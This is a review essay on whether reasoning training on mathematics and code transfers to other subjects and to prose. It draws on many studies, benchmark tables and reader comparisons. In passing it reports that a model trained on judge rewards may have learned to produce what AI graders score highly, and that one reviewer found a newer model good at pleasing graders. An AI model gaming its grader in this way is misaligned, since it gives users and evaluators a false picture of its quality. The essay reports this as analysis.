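*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts subjects by the reasoning they require. Structured reasoning, which includes mathematics and code, follows deterministic logical steps in a precise notation. Unstructured reasoning has no fixed sequence of steps and requires broader knowledge, interpretation and a tolerance for ambiguity. The paper's examples of unstructured reasoning are medical, legal and financial questions, which it calls knowledge-intensive.

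To test this division, they had one language model solve sample questions and another label each step of its reasoning by type, such as planning or checking. They then compared the mix of steps in each subject, using a measure that is zero when two mixes are identical. Math and code were closest, at 0.18. The knowledge questions differed from math by 0.29 and from code by 0.69.

Hu and colleagues then compared each of 18 downloadable models with the model it was trained from, using 16 benchmarks. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. But eight of the 18 models got worse in their own subjects, and six improved outside them. One model trained on math and code fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, a test of whether statements about a table are true or false. Guessing would score about 50%, so this too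 looks like a failure to answer in the expected format.

For a cleaner comparison, they used GRPO to train three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions. One copy trained on 40,000 math problems, another on 40,000 programming problems, and the third on 40,000 knowledge-intensive questions.

| Test | Before training | After math | After code | After knowledge questions |
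|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| MBPP (simple programming) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
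| TabFact (statements about tables) | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

From these runs and the audit, Hu and colleagues conclude that transfer is one-way. Training on knowledge questions helped with math, but training on math or code did not help with knowledge questions. Math training did help with code. They suggest that unstructured reasoning includes most of what structured reasoning needs, but not vice versa.

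The individual scores support a weaker conclusion. Math and code training did not improve knowledge test scores overall, but the losses came almost entirely from MedQA and FinBench, and the copy trained on knowledge questions lost even more on both, so something about the training run, rather than the subject, may have caused the decline. The evidence for transfer from knowledge to math is also weak. The knowledge-trained copy gained one point on GSM8K and 4.4 on AIME, which has only 30 problems. Among the four models in the audit trained on neither math nor code, an instruction-following model's AIME score rose from 2.9% to 56.2%, while that of the larger of two finance models fell from 67.5% to 22.1%.

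In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (such as predicting what a piece of code will output) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time, and also trained a version on all six subjects together.

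The models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other subjects, but improved substantially at logic, simulation and tables only after training on those kinds of problems. Cheng, Hao and colleagues attribute this to pretraining. The models had already read a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so practice in almost any subject could bring out what they knew, but they had to learn less familiar tasks directly. The pattern was similar at both model sizes. Training on other subjects also raised scores more on easy math and code tests than on hard ones.

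*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B-Base on any one of four subjects raised its MATH-500 score by about 20 points. Its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly from training on the same subject.

GURU reports a large gap on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on all six subjects scored 45.2, while two models of the same size that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics scored 0.5 and 1.2. The test gives partial credit, so scores near zero again suggest that the scoring program could not parse the answers. On IFEval, an instruction-following test that none of the models had trained for, the six-subject model scored 55.5 and one of the math-trained models scored 55.3, so adding five more subjects made almost no difference.

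### Long solutions, checking and backtracking

A small amount of SFT on mathematics can also improve logic, provided that the solutions are long. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested LIMO, the SFT model from Huan and colleagues' audit. LIMO is an ordinary Qwen chat model fine-tuned on 817 math problems with long solutions that include checks and corrections. It beat the original chat model on all six non-math tests. Scores rose from 26.4 to 44.5 on a set of zebra puzzles and from 65.4 to 73.1 on LogiQA, a test of logical reading.

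Its answers had also become much longer. On LogiQA they grew from about 410 tokens to 2,300, and on GPQA from 440 to 4,000. Zhou and colleagues tested whether length mattered using another model, s1.1, which had been fine-tuned on 1,000 long solutions, mostly to math problems. They had GPT-4o shorten the solutions to about 420 tokens each, then repeated the fine-tuning with the short versions. The model trained on long solutions scored 73.9 on LogiQA, and the one trained on short solutions scored 59.6. On seven of the eight tests, including LogiQA, the short-solution model scored below the chat model that both had started from. The problems were the same, so the benefit must have come from how the solutions were written.

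These results fit Ord's finding that much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from writing more. A model that learns from mathematics to keep thinking can carry that useful habit over to logic puzzles without necessarily getting better at each step of the logic.

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, studied such habits directly by testing transfer in the other direction. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute on four kinds of logic puzzle and tested it on hard mathematics. The model's earlier training had included mathematics, but the new training contained none. The new training began with supervised fine-tuning on puzzle solutions from DeepSeek's reasoning model and continued with reinforcement learning, in which a program scored the finished puzzles.

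They gave the model 32 attempts at each of 100 olympiad problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. They also trained a classifier to label passages of the model's reasoning by function, such as calculating, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking (abandoning an approach and returning to an earlier point).

| Stage | Problems solved | Checks per attempt | Hypotheses per attempt | Backtracks per attempt |
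|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16% | 0.1 | almost none | almost none |
| After SFT on puzzles | 23% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.41 |
| After reinforcement learning | 29% | 5.6 | 0.6 | 0.08 |

Supervised fine-tuning on puzzles taught the model to check its work, form hypotheses and backtrack, and the model used these skills in mathematics too. Reinforcement learning then increased checking but cut backtracking by 80%, so the model gave up on an approach less often and spent longer alternating between calculation and checking.

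Maniparambil and colleagues suspected that the lost habits were still useful, so in another run they gave extra reward to correct solutions that the SFT model would have been unlikely to write. Backtracking and hypotheses returned towards their earlier levels, and the share of problems solved rose to 36%. The gains at each stage were only six or seven problems, and improvements on two other math tests were smaller. Still, the experiment suggests that although checking and backtracking can both carry over from one subject to another, rewarding correct answers may strengthen one and weaken the other.

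Both habits could plausibly help with a business plan or a legal argument. But even if the habit of checking carries over, it may be less useful there, because a writer has no way to check whether a paragraph is persuasive that gives as clear a result as checking a puzzle or a calculation.

### Why reinforcement learning disturbs a model less

Huan and colleagues explain the difference between their two training methods by how much each changes the model. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every possible next token. On IFEval's instructions, the RL model's divergence from the starting model was 0.019. For a second SFT model, which had imitated shorter solutions, it was 0.283, about 15 times as large. On math problems, the divergence was 0.084 for the RL model and 0.372 for the SFT model.

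One of their examples is a request for a resignation email. They looked for tokens that the trained model chose but the starting model would have ranked lower. The RL model's email had 14, including "Write" and "formally". The SFT model trained to imitate long reasoning had 158 in its response, many of them words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". It wrote as if it were solving a math problem, though the task hardly needed that. Part of the difference comes from length, since a longer response has more tokens that could differ.

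The explanation is incomplete, however, because the size of the shift in a model's internal representations, the patterns of activity that an input produces inside the network, does not predict how much its performance drops. Huan and colleagues measured this shift on non-reasoning tasks. It was almost the same for the RL model (36.9 units) and the long-reasoning SFT model (38.2), yet their average scores on those tasks were 53.2 and 21.1. The short-solution SFT model shifted about three times as far (113.7) but scored 29.0, better than the other SFT model.

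The abstract of a later version of the study, for ICML 2026, attributes transfer more specifically to on-policy training, in which a model learns from text it wrote itself, whether the feedback comes from rewards or supervision (*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*). GRPO is on-policy because it only makes the model's own attempts more or less likely. Ordinary SFT pushes the model towards another author's wording, including habits unrelated to the mathematics. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) offers some support from on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the answers and a teacher model guides it. Training on code or science questions generally improved the student's mathematics too, and the choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions.

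Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose a mathematical account of why transfer can help one task and hurt another. They treat a model as choosing an approach to a problem and then carrying it out. Under their simplifying assumptions, training on one problem changes the probability of each approach to a new problem as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × (probability on the training problem after training / probability before)^c

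Here *c* measures how similar the two problems look to the model, and the resulting probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If *c* is zero, training on one problem doesn't change how the model approaches the other. Suppose a model is equally likely to approach any problem by calculation or by weighing considerations, and training on a math problem raises its probability of calculating from 50% to 90%. If *c* is 0.5 for a new task, the probability of calculation is multiplied by the square root of 1.8 and the probability of weighing considerations by the square root of 0.2. After rescaling, the model calculates 75% of the time, which helps if the new task calls for calculation and hurts if it doesn't.

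SFT is riskier in this account because it reinforces only the approach in the demonstration, while reinforcement learning favours every approach that reaches the right answer. Across 240 questions, Qwen's solutions used an average of 3.24 distinct approaches per question before math training and 2.66 after. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in 16 attempts by the starting model, though some of these approaches may have been rare rather than new.

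### Why the studies reach different answers

The starting model explains much of the disagreement. A pretrained model has never learned to answer questions neatly, so almost any reinforcement learning can raise its scores. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, math training raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 79.7 to 92.2, while its answers became shorter. But the smaller 7-billion-parameter model had scored slightly higher, 80.5, before any math training, and Alibaba's ordinary chat version of the 32-billion-parameter model scored 93.3. Math training therefore improved the larger model about as much as conventional chat training did.

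Hu and colleagues started from a model that had already been trained to imitate R1's reasoning, so it had fewer new habits to learn. Math training lowered its scores outside mathematics by an average of 1.81 points. The same training raised those scores by 1.41 points in Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model that had not been trained to imitate R1. Hu and colleagues emphasise that both models gained about five points more inside mathematics than outside it. The change from a loss to a gain is at least as important for the question of transfer.

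The same training data can have opposite effects on different models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained both Qwen and Google's chat model Gemma-3-12B on their math problems. On a test of using software tools, Gemma's score rose from 43.3 to 52.6, while Qwen's fell from 30.9 to 22.7. On planning puzzles, Gemma's score fell by 4.3 points and Qwen's rose by 11.8. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training further improved its code and math scores but lowered its instruction-following score from 59.6 to 56.7. Before any of this training, that score was 66.2.

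The difference between SFT and reinforcement learning is also less sharp than Huan and colleagues' first experiment implied. LIMO and the puzzle-trained model both transferred skills learned through SFT. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* finds that performance in other subjects can dip early in fine-tuning and then recover, so a short run may make SFT look worse than it is. Its results depend on good solutions and a capable starting model, and safety deteriorated even where reasoning improved. Safety also declined in Qwen after reinforcement learning on math, with its score on a test of refusing harmful requests falling from 74.0 to 66.3.

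More training on one subject does not reliably increase transfer to others. As Hu and colleagues extended their math training, the gap between gains inside and outside mathematics widened and then levelled off. The finance score fell at every checkpoint, from 52.0 before training to 46.9 after two passes through the data. In GURU, replacing a mixture of math problems with mostly hard ones raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.8 to 21.7 but lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks, from 82.3 to 73.1. At least for small models, these results favour Branwen's expectation that concentrated training produces specialists over Besiroglu's view of reasoning as a general skill.

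Evidence on model size is weaker. GURU's pattern was much the same at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found no clear benefit from size, but some of their comparisons also changed the starting model. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), math training brought only marginal gains in code and science, and larger models got worse at zebra puzzles. That study included models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the other controlled experiments stopped at 32 billion, both far fewer than R1 has. The difference in the amount of training is smaller, since Cheng, Huang and colleagues' 200 steps involved about 1.6 million graded answers, nearly a third as many as R1-Zero's training. When they extended the run to 350 steps, the earlier results predicted math scores well but code and planning scores less reliably. Extrapolating to the largest models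 is riskier than extrapolating to a longer run.

### Fixed answers in almost every test

These experiments are further from open-ended judgment than the labels "non-reasoning" and "unstructured" can suggest. CoQA has reference answers, a program grades IFEval, and Hu and colleagues' medical, legal and financial tests have answer keys. A model can answer a legal exam question correctly without being able to decide which argument a client should lead with, and none of these tests measures that ability.

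The resignation email is the closest these experiments come to ordinary writing, but Huan and colleagues used it only to count changed words, not to test whether readers would prefer one email to another. R1's reasoning stage had little effect on its scores for open-ended answers. That result is more direct evidence about open-ended work than any of these single-subject runs, even though R1's training covered more than one subject.

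Huan and colleagues have released their models, so testing them on essays would be easy, but the comparison would not be quite fair. The starting model has had no chat training, so readers might prefer the RL model merely because it answers the request. Zhou and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in some of their SFT experiments by giving the math-trained model and its comparison model the same general conversation data. Researchers could do the same here by giving the starting model and the RL model identical chat training. They could then ask both for essays, plans and advice of equal length, and have readers compare the results without knowing which model wrote which.

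## Writing: o1-preview, GPT-5.2 and tests of thinking before prose

Letting a language model think before it writes improves its prose far less than its mathematics. In the closest like-for-like test, thinking raised scores on two writing benchmarks by about 1% or less, while scores on a mathematics competition doubled or tripled. In blind comparisons of stories, human readers also give reasoning models a modest advantage at best. These results do not show that reinforcement learning on mathematics makes prose worse. Users did find the prose of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI reasoning model, harder to read than that of an older model, but OpenAI's chief executive attributed this to the company's priorities.

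### OpenAI's blind vote and the Chatbot Arena

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1, and compared it with GPT-4o, its main model at the time, which answered without a long chain of thought. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how human trainers saw two anonymous answers to a difficult open-ended request, one from each model, and voted for the one they preferred. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some natural-language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a newsletter report on the release, says they preferred GPT-4o for personal writing.

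GPT-4o and o1-preview differed in more than their training on checkable problems. Being newer and spending longer on each answer could have helped o1-preview's writing as well as its mathematics, but it still didn't win on personal writing. One possible reason is that OpenAI had spent more time refining GPT-4o as a chatbot. OpenAI didn't report the number of votes, so it is hard to say how reliable the result is.

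Public votes on Chatbot Arena seemed to contradict OpenAI's result, but they are weak evidence that o1-preview wrote better than GPT-4o. The site ranked o1-preview first in every category that month, according to The Decoder's *Chatbot Arena*. That is good evidence that people liked the model overall, but a first place can reflect a narrow lead, and Arena voters choose their own requests and compare many models, not just these two. The Decoder also warned that o1-preview had received just under 3,000 votes. If a tenth of those votes had concerned creative writing, the margin of error on a win rate in that category would have been almost 6 percentage points either way.

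### The same model with and without thinking

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *R²-Write*. They tested three pairs of downloadable models on two writing benchmarks and two sets of math problems. In each pair, one model answered directly and the other thought first. WritingBench has more than 1,200 tasks, from fiction to business and legal documents, and a model trained for grading scores each answer on five criteria chosen for the task. HelloBench covers long answers such as summaries and story continuations, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded these.

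| Test | Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Instruct → Thinking | DeepSeek, V3.1 → R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 71.2 → 71.8 (+0.8%) | 78.2 → 79.1 (+1.2%) | 78.8 → 79.0 (+0.3%) |
| HelloBench | 71.9 → 72.2 (+0.4%) | 79.8 → 80.4 (+0.7%) | 77.4 → 78.0 (+0.7%) |
| MATH-500 | 86.8 → 96.4 (+11%) | 88.2 → 97.5 (+11%) | 92.2 → 98.8 (+7%) |
| AIME 2025 | 20.9 → 67.3 (+222%) | 24.6 → 73.9 (+200%) | 43.9 → 87.5 (+99%) |

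Low starting scores again inflate the relative gains on AIME. MATH-500 is a fairer comparison, because the models started even higher on it than on the writing tests and still gained 7–11%. The share of the gap between the starting score and 100 that thinking closed also accounts for the starting point. That share was 59–78% on AIME, 73–85% on MATH-500 and 1–4% on the writing tests.

The highest achievable score on a writing test may be well below 100. But even if GPT-5's 85.9 were the highest possible score on WritingBench, thinking would have closed only 3–12% of the gap. The grader can also detect improvement, since Qwen3-8B's score rose to 83.8 when Liu and colleagues trained it specifically for writing.

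That last score puts a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (82.2) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (81.8). The small model may write better than both, but it was trained on rewards from another model judge, so it may have learned to produce what such judges score highly. WritingBench scores may therefore partly reflect qualities that readers don't care about.

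Only the Qwen3-8B pair compares a single model with thinking switched on and off. Alibaba trained the two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B separately, and DeepSeek released V3.1 about three months after R1-0528, so those pairs differ in training as well as thinking.

This makes the Qwen3-8B result the best measure of what a chain of thought adds to prose, but it is weak evidence about what the training added. Both modes use the same network, so if reinforcement learning had made that network a better writer in general, both scores would rise and the difference between them would not show the improvement. R1's reasoning stage is a more direct test of the training, and it did little for open-ended answers.

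### Plans without revisions

To find out why thinking helped so little, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort passages from the models' chains of thought into five types: setting a subgoal, working backwards from the intended result, summing up progress, checking work, and backtracking. Claude also assessed whether each passage had helped to produce a good answer.

Checking and backtracking contributed a good deal to correct answers on MATH-500. On WritingBench, the models mostly set subgoals before writing, such as what each section should cover, and rarely checked their work or backtracked.

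Maniparambil and colleagues saw the habit of checking carry over from logic puzzles to mathematics. The models in *R²-Write*, however, checked their work in mathematics but rarely did so when asked for prose, perhaps because mistakes in prose are harder to spot.

Some faults in prose, though, are errors that a careful reader could point out, including missed instructions, repetition, wrong facts and bad citations. Liu and colleagues separate these from matters of taste and expected revision to help with them. Training on examples that include revision produced a higher WritingBench score than training on an ordinary reasoning model's output (80.7 against 78.8), but model judges both selected the examples and graded the results. The lack of revision plausibly holds reasoning models back in prose, but nobody has yet shown this with human readers.

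A theory of why chains of thought work gives another reason to expect less from them in prose. In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) treat a problem as a choice among N possible answers, exactly one of which is right. They estimate that the error grows in proportion to N^(2/d), where d measures the complexity of the inputs. A chain of thought replaces this choice with n smaller ones, each among m options, and the total error is at most proportional to n × m^(2/d). If d is 4, a direct choice among 1,000 answers gives √1,000, or about 31.6. Three successive choices among ten options give 3 × √10, or about 9.5, so the error limit falls by more than two-thirds.

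The argument depends on each step having a right choice. Nadgir and colleagues also measured how uncertain Qwen3-32B was about the next token, and found about ten times less uncertainty in worked solutions to school math problems than in encyclopedia text. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, and picking one of them isn't an error. Breaking the task into steps may still help with plot or structure, but the theory gives no reason to expect a gain like the one in mathematics.

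### Readers and model judges disagree about stories

Model judges graded all the writing in *R²-Write*, so they might have missed improvements that human readers would have noticed. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) suggests that judges more often make the opposite error, seeing improvements that human readers don't. Seven people read 60 pairs of stories, each with one story from a reasoning model and one from an ordinary model. A model judge scored the same stories for psychological depth, on qualities such as authenticity and engagement.

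| Comparison | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | 95% confidence interval | Pairs in which the judge chose the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 52.6–69.5% | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 55.9–72.7% | 20 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 33.7–50.9% | 19 of 20 |

Readers modestly preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o, but GPT-5 came out more than a year later and differed in far more than its reasoning. Asking GPT-5 to think harder produced a rise of only 2.9 points, well within the margin of error.

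R1 and V3 are more closely matched because they share a base model, and there readers leaned towards V3, the model without the long reasoning training. The interval just includes 50%, so the two may be equally good. The votes don't support Xeophon's early impression that R1 wrote better stories than V3. On AlpacaEval, however, a model judge put R1 well ahead, so R1 may be better at everyday requests but no better at stories.

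Only seven readers took part, and their tastes varied widely. One chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another only 36.7%. A different seven might have reversed the result for R1, but they would have had to agree almost completely to match the judge's 59 out of 60.

The judge may have been responding to style. It scored stories with shorter sentences as more engaging (a correlation of −0.70 with sentence length), and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences. The correlation doesn't prove that sentence length caused the scores. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* also reports a sharp disagreement between model judges and readers over a pair of stories written to a prompt to hide something from the reader until the very end. All five model judges preferred GPT-5's story on every measure, but only two of the seven readers preferred it overall.

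The tiny gains on WritingBench are compatible with a judge that nearly always picks the reasoning model. If the judge rates each of that model's stories very slightly higher, it will choose them almost every time, but the average score will barely move. If model judges do favour the style of reasoning models, the gains in *R²-Write* are more likely to be too high than too low.

Creative writing rankings that rely on model judges share this weakness. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of stories and found that they did much worse when one story was written by a person and the other by a language model, because they tended to prefer the model's. The benchmark always counts the human story in those pairs as better, which some readers would dispute. Rankings based on human votes avoid the model judges' biases, but they depend heavily on who votes.

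### GPT-5.2 and the cost of neglect

At a town hall for developers in January 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was more unwieldy and harder to read than GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he said, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had decided to put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another." He hoped later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5.

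At least three explanations fit this case, so it does not clearly show that reasoning training damages prose. The first is Altman's. OpenAI has limited researchers and computing power, and if it devotes less of both to writing examples and readers' preferences, its models' writing will get worse even if training on mathematics does no harm.

Second, GPT-4.5 was an unusually strong model to compare against. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest chat model to date, promoted it for natural conversation and help with writing, and built it to answer without a long chain of thought. The two models in these complaints therefore differ in pretraining and purpose as well as in reinforcement learning.

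The third possibility is interference, where updates that improve mathematics weaken whatever produces readable prose. In smaller experiments, training on math sometimes made a model worse at following instructions, which makes this credible. To detect interference in GPT-5.2, OpenAI would need to train two versions identically for writing, train only one of them on mathematics and code as well, and have readers compare their prose. Altman reported no such comparison. His promise to improve the writing without giving up the reasoning was a forecast, though it suggests that he saw no unavoidable conflict.

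In *Sam Altman Says Oops*, Wilkins asked whether progress in one area would now come at the expense of others. He cites the technology blogger Mehul Gupta, who found GPT-5.2's tone flatter and its translations worse, but also reported that it forgot earlier details in long documents, contradicted itself and misread cross-references. Better reasoning should reduce the last three faults, so the complaints do not fit a simple trade of prose for reasoning. One reviewer's experience is thin evidence, but it suggests that OpenAI had tuned the model for some kinds of work and neglected others.

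Opinions of the writing in OpenAI's later models are mixed. Sudowrite (2026), which sells a writing tool for novelists, said in September that GPT-6 Astra "sounds a bit more human than prior GPTs" in early tests, though Sudowrite benefits from having an attractive new model to offer. Parrott reported in the technology newsletter Every that Every's reviewers would try the model for writing and consulting work.

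GPT-6.2 Astra came out two months later. *深度实测 GPT-6.2* (Zhang, 2026), a hands-on review for the Chinese site ifanr, found it excellent at 3D modelling, games and web design but still weak at writing and communication. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what the user wants. Mowshowitz also thinks it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. Altman conceded at the launch that OpenAI had more work to do on "making the models nice to work with".

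OpenAI's emphasis had not changed much either. The section headings of its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cover professional outputs, computer use, web design, code style and cybersecurity, but not prose. Reviewers' impressions and marketing are not blind tests, so they cannot settle whether OpenAI's newer models write better than GPT-4.5. They do show that reviewers still criticized the models' writing in November 2026, after reasoning had improved enough for OpenAI's models to prove major conjectures in mathematics.

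### Blind comparisons with human writers

Writing that a reviewer considers weak can still please most readers. In March 2026 the *New York Times* published a quiz with five pairs of short passages, one in each pair by a well-known author and the other by Claude. More than 86,000 people took it, and 54% of them preferred the AI passages, according to SmarterX, a company that writes about AI for businesses.

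The result depends a lot on the Carl Sagan passage. *Problems with AI prose*, a blog post on the quiz, lists the share of readers who preferred Claude's version of each passage: 50% for Cormac McCarthy, 49% for Ursula K. Le Guin, 65% for Sagan, 44% for Hilary Mantel and 48% for Elizabeth Bishop. Without the Sagan passage, the average slightly favours the human authors. Claude also wrote its versions by rewriting each author's excerpt in its own voice, so it didn't need to invent a scene or choose a subject.

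The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight complete stories of about 350 words each, four by AI and four by established authors, and asked his blog's readers to rate them. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the 964 voters preferred the AI stories and could not reliably tell them from the human-written ones.

Blind tests are necessary because people judge the same text more harshly when they believe AI helped to write it. In the University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing* (2026), they rated it as less authentic and less enjoyable. But hiding the author does not remove readers' assumptions. Read's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* discusses a 2024 study in which people identified AI poems correctly only 46.6% of the time, worse than chance. They could apparently detect a difference between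 the two kinds of poem, but mistook the AI poems for the human ones. A preference in a blind test may therefore partly reflect what readers think human writing looks like.

Trained writers react differently from the general public. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), 18 professional writers edited 1,057 paragraphs by three non-reasoning models from 2024. The writers agreed on seven kinds of flaw, including clichés and unnecessary exposition, and found no model better than the others. In a later comparison, experts ranked paragraphs edited by writers first, those edited by a language model second, and the originals last. So language models could repair some of their own faults when shown examples of writers' edits.

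Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested whether different training would help more. They asked three language models and writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. The models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, first worked from instructions and examples alone. For 30 of the authors, the researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works.

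Two groups compared the passages without knowing who had written them: 28 people with training in creative writing, most of whom had or were working towards a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), and 516 college-educated general readers. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means the group preferred the human writers, 1 means it had no preference, and above 1 means it preferred AI.

| Readers and question | Models with instructions only | Model fine-tuned on the author's books |
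|---|---|---|
| MFA readers: writing quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| MFA readers: closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| General readers: writing quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |
| General readers: closeness to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |

After fine-tuning, the MFA readers' strong preference for human writing became a mild preference for AI writing. Odds ratios make the margins look larger than they are. For quality, the odds ratio of 1.87 corresponds to choosing the AI passage 58% of the time. General readers chose it 70% of the time. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion analysis with a similar design, found that experts preferred human writing 82.7% of the time before fine-tuning and AI writing 62% of the time afterwards.

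Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that general readers mostly praised flow and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. The experts also agreed with one another more. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement on writing quality before fine-tuning was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers. A developer that trains on the average preferences of general readers would therefore get a weak signal that hardly penalises the clichés experts dislike.

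This improvement matters for the question of transfer because it involved no reinforcement learning and no long chain of thought. GPT-4o got better at literary prose by imitating books, at a median cost of $81 per author, and how much the author had written made little difference. The pretrained model had probably already learned much of what it needed, and chat training had then hidden this under a uniform style. An AI detector flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned model.

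The test conditions still favored the models. The human passages were other writers' imitations of the famous authors, not the authors' own work, the prompts specified the content in detail, and 450 words leave little room for a plot to go wrong. Longer texts seem harder. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), keen readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts. During close reading, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons, or 68%, and the quality of the AI version varied much more within a single book. A translator doesn't have to invent the story, so original fiction of that length would probably be even harder.

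### Sameness that a pair of stories cannot show

A reader comparing two stories can't tell whether the model writes much the same story every time. To measure this more directly, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) collected 1,389 very short stories from models at different stages of training, with up to 20 stories for each of ten prompts. Post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into a finished one, made the stories more predictable.

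Post-training usually includes supervised examples and preference training as well as RLVR, so this does not establish that rewards for correct answers narrow a model's prose. Such rewards do seem to reduce variety in mathematics, since Qwen used fewer distinct approaches to a question after reinforcement learning. That matters little if the remaining approaches reach the right answer. But variety is a large part of what readers want from fiction, and a program that rewards correct answers does nothing to preserve it.

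*Is the Judge Its Twin?* also had the same models choose between pairs of stories. Post-training made the models' own writing more predictable but barely changed their preference for predictable stories. That preference is therefore unlikely to explain the change in their writing, and a model may be able to recognise a fresher story that it would seldom write.

Repeated character names are a small example. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), three readers compared ordinary AI stories with versions written using methods that reduce this repetition. The readers showed no significant preference against the main method on any question, so the added variety did no detectable harm. In most comparisons it brought no detectable benefit either, presumably because readers tire of a name only when they see it in story after story.

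### Claude Fable and the Auden course

By late 2026 the best models could meet writing constraints that most people could not. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick (2026) reported that Claude Fable, which Anthropic released in June, had written a ten-page rhyming poem about a haircut using only words that begin with *s*.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes giving the newer Claude Fable 5.2 a task that required both checkable work and taste. He asked it to recreate a course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, which had 6,000 pages of reading and a final exam that a committee of students called "impossible and inhumane". Mollick wanted a fun version that would teach people about poetry rather than punish them. The model built a website covering the 35 major works on the reading list,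 annotated with what Auden had written about them elsewhere. It used separate agents to criticise every word and to compare claims with their sources. Neither Mollick nor other AI models found major errors, and he estimated the work would have taken people months.

The first version, a fifteen-week course website with tests, was "accurate and joyless". Mollick told the model to make something beautiful, and it produced a children's game that involved ringing bells. At his request it also added notes on the poems' metre and diction, but these confidently offered interpretations that took no account of what Auden himself had thought. The model noticed none of these problems itself, but it fixed each one within minutes once he pointed it out.

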